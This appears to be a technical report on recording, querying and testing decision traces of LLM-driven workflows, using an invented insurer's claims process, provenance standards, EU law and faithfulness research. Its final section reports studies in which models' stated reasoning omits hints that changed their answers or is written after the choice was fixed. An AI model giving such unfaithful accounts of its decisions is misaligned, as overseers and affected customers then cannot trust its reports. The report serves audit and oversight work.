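# Explaining why an LLM-driven workflow chose a given branch: recording, querying and testing agent decision traces

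## What is a decision trace, and what would count as explaining a branch?

A decision trace is a record of how an automated system chose one course of action over another. Companies now run programs in which a large language model (LLM), a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, picks the next step, such as which tool to call, whether to approve a request, or whether to hand a case to a person. Anyone who later asks why a case went the way it did has to rely on what the program stored at the time, on rerunning the model, or on both. Much of the difficulty is that "why" covers several questions that need different evidence.

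In this report, a workflow is a multi-step program in which a language model chooses at least one next step. A decision point is a place where the run can go one of several ways, called branches, whether code or a model makes the choice. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" more narrowly, for models and tools that follow code paths fixed in advance, and uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Most of the research concerns agents, but it also applies to workflows, because an agent picking a tool and a workflow model picking a branch both choose among options after reading what has happened so far.

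### An invented claims workflow

The example here is an insurer that settles household claims with a four-step program. The insurer, its program, its customers and all figures about them are invented.

1. The type call. A model reads the claim and its attachments and labels it sudden water damage, gradual damage, theft or other.
2. The documents call. A model decides whether to ask the customer for more documents or to go on. If it asks, the claim waits, and this call runs again when the documents arrive.
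3. The limit rule. This is ordinary code with no model in it: every claim above 5,000 euros goes to a person.
4. The outcome call. Code first looks up the policy clauses that match the label, and the customer's claims history. A model then chooses to pay, to refuse or to refer the claim to a person.

Real insurers run similar systems, with more caution about refusals. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, and that cases go to human experts when the system is uncertain. For food-spoilage claims in Australia, the company sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven specialised agents working on simple claims, with a person making the final payout decision. The invented workflow lets a model refuse a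 claim on its own, so there are no human handler's reasons to cite when the customer complains.

In an invented example, a customer claims 1,840 euros for a kitchen floor ruined by water from a washing machine. Her only attachment is a plumber's note that gives a failed hose joint as the cause and mentions old staining under the unit. The type call labels the claim gradual damage. The documents call continues without requesting anything more, and the claim passes the limit rule. The lookups return a clause excluding leaks that build up over time and a record of two earlier claims in three years, both paid. The outcome call writes a few sentences saying that the staining points to a long-standing leak, then chooses to refuse the claim.

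The trace of this run is the time-ordered record of its inputs, model calls, reasoning text, tool calls, results and routes taken. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in LLM agents, similarly describes an agent's trace as a sequence of actions, the resulting observations and, where the system recorded it, the agent's reasoning.

### What a model does at a decision point

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one; a token's share is its token probability. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

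pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose that the outcome call for another claim is about to write its final word, that "refuse", "refer" and "pay" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that no other token has a real chance. At T = 1 the three probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one run in three on the same input takes a branch other than the most likely one. The probability of "refuse" rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token wins every time, at least in theory.

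There is a complication. Many models write reasoning text before they answer, the so-called chain of thought. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents such an output as a reasoning trace R, taken sentence by sentence, followed by an answer A. The program samples R too, and the model reads R when it writes the answer. A token probability of 99% on "refuse" may therefore mean only that the model has just written a paragraph in favour of refusing. The probability of branch b on input x has to count all the paragraphs it might have written:

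P(b | x) = Σ_R P(R | x) · P(b | x, R).

For agents in general, *When to Intervene?* writes the next action as a draw, aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τ≤ₜ), where g is the goal, τ≤ₜ is the trace so far, and π is the agent's policy, which maps the goal and trace to probabilities over actions. The branch recorded in a trace is a single draw from that distribution. The trace does not show how other draws would have come out unless someone logged the probabilities or reran the step.

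### Quoting the rule and quoting the output

A hypothetical claim for 6,200 euros goes to a person because a rule sends all claims above 5,000 euros to a person. The rule quoted in this explanation is the same text that the workflow ran. Anyone can tell from it that the plumber's note made no difference, that a claim for 4,900 euros would have gone on to the outcome call, and that another claim for 6,200 euros tomorrow will also go to a person.

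One can still ask why the insurer set the limit there. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, distinguishes two senses of "why", following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "How come?" asks for the process, and "what for?" asks for a purpose. Planets are round through physics alone, while ball bearings are round because designers wanted them round. The question about the limit has an answer in both senses, since a person wrote the rule for a purpose.

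Quoting the outcome call gives the word "refuse" and some sentences about staining. The sentences are appealing largely because they read like an answer to "what for?" But the model generated them as output on the way to the branch, and they need not describe the computation that produced them or the choice. The stated reason is faithful only if it matches what influenced the choice. *TriEx* (2026), a framework for studying LLM agents in games, sensibly treats stated reasons as a hypothesis to test. The agent must state its reasons before it acts, and the environment stores them beside the action in a decision trace.

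### Five questions inside one "why"

An engineer, an auditor and the customer can all ask why the workflow refused the kitchen claim and want quite different things.

The engineer usually starts by asking what happened, such as which label the type call gave and whether the history lookup returned or timed out. A complete trace answers these questions directly. Here it shows that the label was gradual damage, both lookups returned, and the outcome call selected refusal. The trade publication TechTarget calls this level of record an "audit trail", which shows what happened, when, and which user or system did it. It also recommends a "decision trail" covering the evidence available, how the AI interpreted it, which rule or policy applied, and who owned the final decision.

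That is closer to the auditor's question, which is what evidence supported the choice. The auditor would compare the plumber's note with the exclusion clause and ask whether together they warrant a refusal. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) also separates what an agent chose from whether the available evidence justified it. It adds that when a choice is made within generated reasoning, someone has to identify the alternatives and the criterion before judging the choice's quality. In the kitchen claim, the alternatives are easy to identify (pay, refuse, refer) and the criterion is the policy wording, but both can be hard to identify in free-running agents.

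What influenced the choice is a separate question, such as whether the two earlier claims made the outcome call more likely to refuse. An engineer needs the answer to fix the workflow, and an auditor needs it when she suspects an improper influence.

The customer, who may have a legal right to an answer, mostly wants to know why the workflow refused her claim instead of paying it. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, everyday why-questions nearly always have the form "why P rather than Q?", even when Q is unstated. On the account in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), an answer must name something that helped to cause P and point out that nothing comparable occurred in the events that ended without Q. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton for the point that one can answer such a question completely without knowing all the causes of the event, because only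 the difference between the two cases matters. The answer therefore changes with Q. A remark about old staining may explain why the workflow refused the claim rather than paying it. But suppose the customer asks why it refused the claim rather than referring it, and the prompt tells the model to refer claims whose documents disagree. Then the answer is unrelated to the staining, because the file held only one document and so nothing could disagree.

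The last question is whether the workflow would take the same branch again. The engineer asks this before release, the auditor asks it when checking that the insurer treats like claims alike, and the customer might ask it before deciding whether to resubmit. The share of reruns that take the same branch is called agreement. It does not measure whether refusing was right, and it does not explain the refusal to the customer. If she learned that 90 of 100 reruns end in refusal, she would still not know what was wrong with her claim. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with an underlying cause.

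*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) finds that work on traces aims mainly at debugging and failure analysis, which serves engineers much better than regulators, deployers and end users.

### Support and influence

The questions about evidence and influence are the easiest pair to confuse, because a sentence like "it refused because of the exclusion clause" can answer either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey that models a run as a graph with typed links, gives a separate test for each relation.

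An item supports a decision if its content, assumed true, raises the justification for that decision above a threshold fixed in advance. A third party can judge this by reading the item and the proposition the decision rests on, without knowing anything about the run. An item can therefore support a decision even if the model never read it. Being in the input, being cited by the model, or changing the output is not enough to make an item support the decision.

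Influence needs a rerun. Remove the item or alter it, let the model choose again, and see whether the branch changes. For the limit rule the plain counterfactual will do: had the amount been lower, the claim would not have gone to a person. A sampled branch calls for the probabilistic version, on which a cause is something that makes its effect more likely. The influence of item c on branch b is then

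P(b | x) − P(b | x without c).

Suppose the insurer reruns the outcome call on the kitchen claim, and the model refuses the claim 90 times in 100. With the claims history removed, it refuses 40 times in 100, so the history lookup has a large influence of 0.5. But the policy doesn't make earlier paid claims a ground for refusing this one, so the history doesn't support the refusal. Wang and colleagues work through the same kind of case, in which a tool output changes a decision without justifying it, and note that annotators often disagree about it.

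A reason can also support a decision without having caused it. Suppose removing the exclusion clause left the refusals at 90 in 100. The clause would still support the refusal, and the insurer could honestly cite it in court, but it would be the wrong explanation of why the model refused. The clause's presence in the input doesn't show that it supports the refusal or that it caused it, since a step can take in ten items and depend on only one.

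Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour the action and which guide her. Support matches normative reasons well, but influence only loosely matches motivating reasons, because the claims history can shift the model's probabilities without the model taking it to favour anything.

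Both tests have problems. Reruns cost money, and removing an item can leave an input unlike the model's usual inputs. Judging support depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. For example, two experienced claims handlers could easily disagree about whether old staining under a washing machine warrants refusing a claim when the same note blames a failed hose joint, and no amount of logging would settle the disagreement.

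### One prediction and a whole trajectory

Most established methods for explaining AI systems address a single prediction. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write that case as y = f(x): a fixed mapping f takes an input x to an output y, and an explanation says, for instance, how much each feature of x contributed to y. An agent instead produces a trajectory,

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

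where sₜ is its internal state at step t, aₜ the action it takes (tool calls included) and oₜ the observation that comes back. Success and failure belong to the whole sequence. The question about a step becomes why this action now, given the alternatives and the current state. Scoring the input features of a single step can still help, on their account, provided one also has the set of actions considered, the state that conditioned the choice, and some way of composing the local explanations into an account of the run.

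The invented claim shows what goes missing otherwise. Treat the outcome call as f, with everything it read as x. A flawless explanation of that one prediction might say that the exclusion clause and the claims history together produced the refusal. But code fetched that clause only because the type call had labelled the claim gradual damage. Suppose the type call gives that label in 10% of runs and sudden water damage in the other 90%, and that the outcome call refuses 90% of the time after the first label and 5% after the second. Leaving the documents call aside, the chance of a refusal from the start is

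0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135.

Two thirds of those refusals (0.09 of 0.135) pass through a label that the workflow gives one time in ten. The unlikely event in the customer's case was that label, given at the first step, so someone who studies only the last step will miss it. Whether the refusal would happen again depends on where the rerun starts. It recurs 90% of the time from the outcome call, but only 13.5% of the time from the claim form.

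Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that errors early in a chain of reasoning can propagate through the steps that depend on them, and that interpretability techniques developed for static models are poorly suited to tracing those errors.

The formal contrast is a little shallower than it looks, though, because the entire claims workflow also maps claim forms to outcomes. One could treat it as a single function f, delete the remark about staining from the plumber's note, and count how often the insurer then pays the claim. Chaduvula and colleagues in effect allow for this, since they class a system as static whenever one evaluates it only at a single prediction, even if it runs loops internally. This test may well be enough for a customer who wants to know why the insurer refused the claim rather than paying it. But an engineer deciding whether to change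 the type call, the lookups or the outcome call needs to see the steps in between.

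## What has to be recorded at a decision point, and how is the record queried?

An engineer can study the steps between the claim form and the refusal only if the workflow stored them as it ran. The program builds the input to the outcome call in memory, sends it and discards it. Nobody can reliably rebuild it months later from the customer's file, because the file, the policy wording and the program may all have changed.

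### One record, field by field

The table shows the invented insurer's record of the outcome call on the kitchen claim. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody can answer from the record without it.

| Field | Entry for the kitchen claim (invented) | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run 20931, outcome call, 14 September 2026, 10:22 | Which other steps belong to this case? |
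| Assembled context | The whole input as sent: instructions, claim form, plumber's note, clause 4.2, claims history | What could the model have taken into account? |
| Branches on offer | Pay, refuse, refer | Why refuse rather than refer? |
| Prompt version | Outcome prompt, version 7 | Did new wording change the refusals? |
| Model version | The name requested and the exact version that answered | Did the provider change the model? |
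| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, no seed | Under what conditions should a rerun take place? |
| Tool results | Clause 4.2 in its January 2026 wording; two earlier claims, both paid; no timeouts | Did the model have the right facts? |
| Reasoning text | Four sentences about staining, complete | What reason did the model state? |
| Raw output | "Refuse" | What did the model answer? |
| Token probabilities | Refuse 0.97, refer 0.02, pay 0.01 | How close was the final word? |
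| Routing code | Version 12, which reads the last word and refers the claim if it finds no known branch | How did the text become a branch? |
| Final outcome | Refusal letter sent, complaint open | Was the choice right? |

The context entry has to hold the text sent to the model, after the program has filled in its templates, added the lookups and cut anything too long. Storing the claim form and the plumber's note separately is not enough. If the program drops the end of long attachments, the remark about staining might never have reached the model, even though the customer's file still contains it.

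The available branches can change from case to case. Suppose the insurer's code removes "pay" whenever a fraud check is pending. A record with only "refuse" would then look like a choice among three options when the model had two.

The record should keep the model's raw output together with the routing code that read it. Suppose an older version of the code took the first branch name it found, and the model's output ended with "There is no ground to refuse, so pay". The code would match "refuse", and the workflow would refuse a claim that the model had chosen to pay. An engineer who could see only the branch would blame the model and start rewriting the prompt.

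The workflow must request token probabilities when it makes the call, and not every provider returns them. If the model reasons before choosing a branch, rerunning the call gives a better estimate of how likely each branch was. Reruns require a record of the model version and sampling settings, though even identical settings do not guarantee identical output.

The final outcome may not be known until perhaps a year later, when an ombudsman or a court has ruled. The insurer should append it as a new entry with the same identifiers and leave the old entry unchanged. Without outcomes, nobody can work out how often high-confidence refusals were right.

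### Spans and parent links

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of running software. Its traces consist of spans. A span is the record of one operation, with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. It also carries the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it, so a viewer can rebuild the run as a tree:

```
claim run 20931
├─ type call
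├─ documents call
├─ limit rule
└─ outcome step
   ├─ clause lookup
   ├─ history lookup
   ├─ outcome call
   └─ routing code
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the names and meanings of attributes for model calls, retrieval and tools. Separate fields record the model requested (e.g. "gpt-4") and the model that answered (e.g. "gpt-4-0613"), so the trace can show that the model changed even if the requested name did not. The conventions also recommend recording temperature and similar settings. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, but according to the conventions, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely.

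By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs. Users also have to switch on the capture of retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. An insurer that installed standard instrumentation with its default settings could see that the outcome call took two seconds, used 3,900 input tokens and ended normally, but would have no record of the plumber's note or the refusal.

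For production systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span, which seems right for insurance claims. However, the entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so the insurer must also keep every past wording of clause 4.2.

Some fields in the invented record have no standard attribute. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no attribute for the prompt's version or for token probabilities, though it includes the prompt's name and a count of reasoning tokens. When an agent picks a tool, the tool definitions come close to a list of branches, but there is no attribute for options written in a prompt, such as "pay, refuse, refer". The insurer would have to define these attributes itself.

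The standard is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), a post for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) had found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents. A team adopting the current names should store the convention version with each trace, or its queries will silently miss records when a field name changes.

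### Typed relations between items

Parent links show which operation started which, but not what passed between them. In the tree above, nothing connects the clause lookup to the type call, although the lookup fetched clause 4.2 only because of the label "gradual damage". Provenance is the record of which items in a run came from, used or supported which others. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published a general model for provenance called W3C PROV in 2013.

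PROV has three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is the person or software responsible for an activity. Typed relations connect them, among them *used* and *wasGeneratedBy*. With these two, the engineer can walk back from the refusal to the remark that set it off:

```
refusal                  wasGeneratedBy  outcome call
outcome call             used            clause 4.2 (as retrieved)
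clause 4.2 (retrieved)   wasGeneratedBy  clause lookup
clause lookup            used            label "gradual damage"
label "gradual damage"   wasGeneratedBy  type call
type call                used            plumber's note
```

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to systems built on language models. Each model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a model, and the model's entry holds the name, provider and temperature. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. A *wasInformedBy* link joins a tool's execution to the model calls behind it. Ordinary program steps are activities in the same graph. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code and wraps the model client, and the open-source system Flowcept then records the inputs, outputs and settings.

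Their example is a workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for printing metal parts layer by layer. A physics model explores control options for the next layer, another routine scores them, and a language model picks one after reading the scores and its own earlier decisions. A bad choice at layer 2 can therefore spread through the rest of the part. Souza and colleagues describe five queries on the graph:

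- the full lineage of a decision, back to the first input
- the options, scores and reasoning at layer 2
- the prompt and response behind a surprising decision
- the later activities that a decision reached
- the origin and spread of faulty data

The queries were run on a workflow that mimics the planned one, because the live link between sensors and simulation was unfinished. The evaluation shows that the queries are possible, but gives no figures for the overhead of capture or for how many links the system misses.

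The fourth query asks how a decision "influenced" later activities, which is more than its search can show. The search follows *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* links, which establish that the model read the layer 2 decision when it chose for layer 3, but not that the decision changed the choice.

### Nine relations and three gaps

The June 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues builds this caution into the graph. Its nodes are either artifacts with content, such as a clause, or occurrences with an actor and a time interval, such as a lookup. Nine types of relation connect the nodes, in four families that each need different evidence to establish a link.

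| Family | Relations | How one establishes the link | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | Usually by reading the log | The outcome call used clause 4.2 |
| Derivation | Derive | By checking whether one content is a transformation of the other | A summary derives from the plumber's note |
| Causal | Trigger, depend-on | By removing something and rerunning, unless code started the step on a known event | The refusal depended on the claims history |
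| Semantic | Support, contradict, invalidate | By comparing contents; invalidation also needs authority and dates | Clause 4.2 supports the refusal |

Order in time is deliberately not a relation. The history lookup ran before the refusal, and that alone establishes no dependence.

Each link also has an origin. The running software emits *instrumented* links. A person or a model adds *inferred* links afterwards. *Declared* links come from the agent's own account, such as a citation in its answer, and Wang and colleagues rank these as the weakest. A link read off the agent's reasoning text is also declared, whether or not that text is faithful. An insurer can store the origin in a column beside every link with little extra work, so that nobody later mistakes the model's citation for a logged fact.

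The survey covers 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. Its authors started from fifteen works and followed citations in both directions. They report three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as debugging, audit and recovery.
- No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.
- The system descriptions say little about protecting traces against later changes.

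These findings apply only to works reached from the fifteen starting points, and no second coder independently checked the ratings. The lack of a benchmark matters most to companies choosing a tracing product. They have no common test of whether a product captures the whole chain, so they would have to plant known faults in their own workflows and see whether the trace leads back to them.

### Three queries on the claims record

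Suppose the insurer keeps two tables, `decisions`, with one row per decision, and `links`, with one row for each item connected to a decision. The relation in `links` is "used" if the item was in the assembled context and "cited" if the stated reason names it. All results below are invented.

If a court struck down clause 4.2, the insurer would need a list of all refusals that used it to know which customers to write to.

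```sql
SELECT DISTINCT d.run_id
FROM decisions d
JOIN links l ON l.decision_id = d.decision_id
WHERE d.decision_point = 'outcome'
  AND d.branch = 'refuse'
  AND l.item_id = 'clause-4.2'
  AND l.relation = 'used';
```

The result is too broad for some purposes, because the lookup gives the model clause 4.2 for every claim labelled "gradual damage", including claims refused for another reason. Replacing "used" with "cited" in the query narrows the list to refusals whose stated reason names the clause. Neither version identifies the refusals that the clause caused, but the claims in the broader list can be rerun without the clause to test for this.

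**The share of each branch by prompt version.**

```sql
SELECT prompt_version, branch, COUNT(*) AS n,
       1.0 * COUNT(*) / SUM(COUNT(*))
         OVER (PARTITION BY prompt_version) AS share
FROM decisions
WHERE decision_point = 'outcome'
GROUP BY prompt_version, branch;
```

| Prompt version | Decisions | Pay | Refuse | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,000 | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| 7 | 1,000 | 71% | 12% | 17% |

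The refusal rate rose by 4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.08 × 0.92/2,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000), or about 1.2 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The prompt may still not be the cause, because version 7 might have gone live in a month with more old leaks. Running both versions on the same stored inputs would show whether the prompt caused the rise, which is another reason to keep the assembled context.

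The insurer's choice of which records to keep can also distort this query's result. Moshkovich and Zeltyn list statistical sampling of traces, more detailed capture after an anomaly and selective retention as ways to limit volume. Suppose the insurer had kept all 160 refusals under version 6 but only one in ten of the other 1,840 decisions. The store would hold 344 rows, and the query would return a refusal rate of 47%. To correct this, each row must include the probability that the system kept it. Weighting each row by one divided by that probability restores the total of 2,000 and the rate of 8%.

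**Cases where the stated reason names a document that the model never received.**

```sql
SELECT c.decision_id, c.item_id
FROM links c
WHERE c.relation = 'cited'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM links u
    WHERE u.decision_id = c.decision_id
      AND u.item_id = c.item_id
      AND u.relation = 'used');
```

The query would match a refusal that mentions "the photographs" when the file held only the plumber's note. It compares citations with the whole context because a customer's attachment reaches the model without retrieval. To check only for retrieval, the insurer would test for a link to a lookup instead.

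The "cited" rows are the weak part, because someone has to extract them from free text with pattern matching or another model. "The plumber's report" and "the plumber's note" may be the same document, and the query will raise a false alarm unless the extraction maps both names to one identifier. The query finds invented sources, but it will miss a reason that cites a real document for something the document does not contain.

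### What stays missing

Model providers do not always return a model's full reasoning. OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of its 2025 reasoning models and offered summaries, and Anthropic returned summaries for its Claude 4 models, while both billed for the full reasoning. Because such terms differ between models and change over time, the record should state whether its reasoning text is complete, a summary or absent. The token count helps a little. An auditor who sees 1,900 reasoning tokens and a three-sentence summary can tell that most of the text is missing, but not what it contained.

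Trimming can make the logged context differ from what the model received. If the program shortens the claim file before the call but logs the original, the record includes text the model never received. If the logging software shortens the text after the call, which OpenTelemetry allows, the record omits text the model did receive. An engineer can detect either problem by comparing the provider's reported input token count with the token count of the stored text.

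The retention period also limits how useful the record is. Ordinary claims under German civil law usually expire after three years, so a dispute can easily outlast a log that the insurer deletes after six months. However, the context holds names, addresses and sometimes health details, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Redaction helps with access but damages the evidence, because the model may treat a claim differently when the customer's name and history are blacked out. Even a perfect record becomes less useful once the provider withdraws the model, since nobody can then rerun the step.

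### Hash chains

A record that the insurer holds is only as good as the insurer's word that nobody changed it. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from a text, and any change to the text gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function. If someone alters record 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A checker recomputes the chain and finds the first mismatch at record 40.

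Brian Kuan's Python package halo-record does this for AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, it writes tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to an append-only file, and it can take in OpenTelemetry spans. Anyone can check the file without a key or an account. The file holds hashes of the arguments and a redacted summary, but never the raw arguments. Such a chain can confirm that a plumber's note produced in court is the one the workflow used, provided someone kept the note, but it cannot replace the decision record.

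The chain shows that nobody edited or reordered the entries, but not that the entries are complete. In Help Net Security's example, an operator deletes a day's embarrassing entries and reseals the chain, and the file remains consistent. To guard against this, a witness outside the operator's control periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint.

The witness is needed even to detect edits, because anyone who can recompute the whole chain after a deletion can also do so after changing a word. A chain held only by its owner therefore protects against accidents and careless insiders but not against the owner. Even a witness cannot detect records that the workflow never wrote. If the recorder crashed during the outcome call, or a developer forgot to connect it, the chain still looks complete to the witness. To find such gaps, the insurer needs an independent count to compare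 against, such as the number of refusal letters it sent or model calls on the provider's bill.

Append-only files are also hard to reconcile with a duty to erase personal data. A workable compromise is to keep only fingerprints of the text in the chain and store the text separately. This lets the insurer delete the text on time without breaking the chain, but it can then no longer rerun the decision.

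### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention prompts, reasoning text or token probabilities.

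Article 19, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers are those who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. An insurer that builds its own workflow can be both. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law.

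Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than a critical infrastructure system. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it.

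The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved its high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (summarized in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law.

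When Article 86 takes effect is less clear. It is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the one with the high-risk duties, and the delay appears to leave its original date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems is in the delayed chapter. On a cautious reading, a person can make little use of Article 86 before December 2027, though a claimant could argue otherwise.

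Perhaps none of this matters for the kitchen claim, because Annex III covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for life and health policies, not where it settles household claims. The customer's better route is Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A refusal that no person reviewed very probably counts as one.

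The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her too poor a risk. The Court held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing rights.

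So the insurer could not answer the kitchen customer by sending her the decision record, but it could hardly answer without one. Because the explanation must cover the principles "actually applied", a general brochure about how the workflow handles leaks would not be enough, and citing clause 4.2 alone would be risky. The claims history is personal data and had a large influence on the refusal in the invented reruns, so an explanation that left it out would be hard to defend as an account of those principles. However, the judgment concerned a credit score and does not deal with a model whose answer can change between two runs on the same data.

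## Do the model's stated reasons explain its choice?

The decision record for the kitchen claim contains four sentences about old staining, and the insurer could most easily answer the customer by copying them into a letter. Whether they explain the model's choice of branch depends partly on when the model wrote them, since they could have influenced the choice only if they came before it.

### Reasons written before, with and after the choice

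In the invented workflow's outcome call, the model writes its reasoning first and the word "refuse" last, so the sentences about staining could have pushed it towards refusing. But the reasoning may leave out other influences, such as the claims history. The model may even have chosen a branch before it wrote anything, since *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered final answers from models' internal activations before the reasoning began.

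Other workflows require the model to return a branch and a reason in separate fields, and the order of the fields matters. If the branch comes first, the model has already written, for example, "refuse" when it starts the reason, so the reason only has to fit that branch. If the reason comes first, it works like a short chain of thought. A model that reasons before replying writes both fields after its reasoning, so the stated reason can draw on that text but may omit most of it.

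Asking for a rationale can also change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models' choices between gambles closer to those of a rational economic agent, while more than half of the reasoning models stayed stable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that such requests can lower accuracy. An insurer that adds a reason field to an existing call should therefore compare the branches chosen before and after the change.

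A recorded reason can also support a different branch from the one the workflow took. In the simulations of *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), the software sampled each action separately from the model's generated text. In 27.2% of 92,874 decisions with visible rationales, the sampled action differed from the one the rationale supported. The software discarded those rationales and could ask the model for new ones to fit the sampled action. The high rate comes from this unusual procedure, but a workflow that picks its branch from token probabilities and takes its reason from generated text would have the same problem.

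The explanation a model gives when someone asks later is the weakest evidence of why it made a choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes this explanation as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given and need not involve whatever drove the decision. Suppose a complaints handler pastes a claim file and the model's decision, "refuse", into a chat and asks why. The model can read both, but the activations from the original call no longer exist, and the original reasoning may be missing too. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, point out that the standard chat templates of two Qwen model generations remove earlier reasoning from the prompt. The handler could test the explanation by changing "refuse" to "pay" in the pasted text and asking again. If the model defends the payment just as fluently, its first explanation was little evidence of what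 caused the refusal.

### The hint test

Researchers usually do not know what really caused a model's choice, so they plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and store its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
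4. Count how many of those have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 and found that biased prompts shifted models' answers without any mention of the bias in the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. On three of eight tasks the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time.

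Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports the best-known rates at which models acknowledge hints that changed their answers. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions, according to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was generally longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

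Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints about unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of hints that gave a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of hints that claimed the model had given that answer before. A workflow can create a similar hint when a call runs a second time and its input includes its earlier answer.

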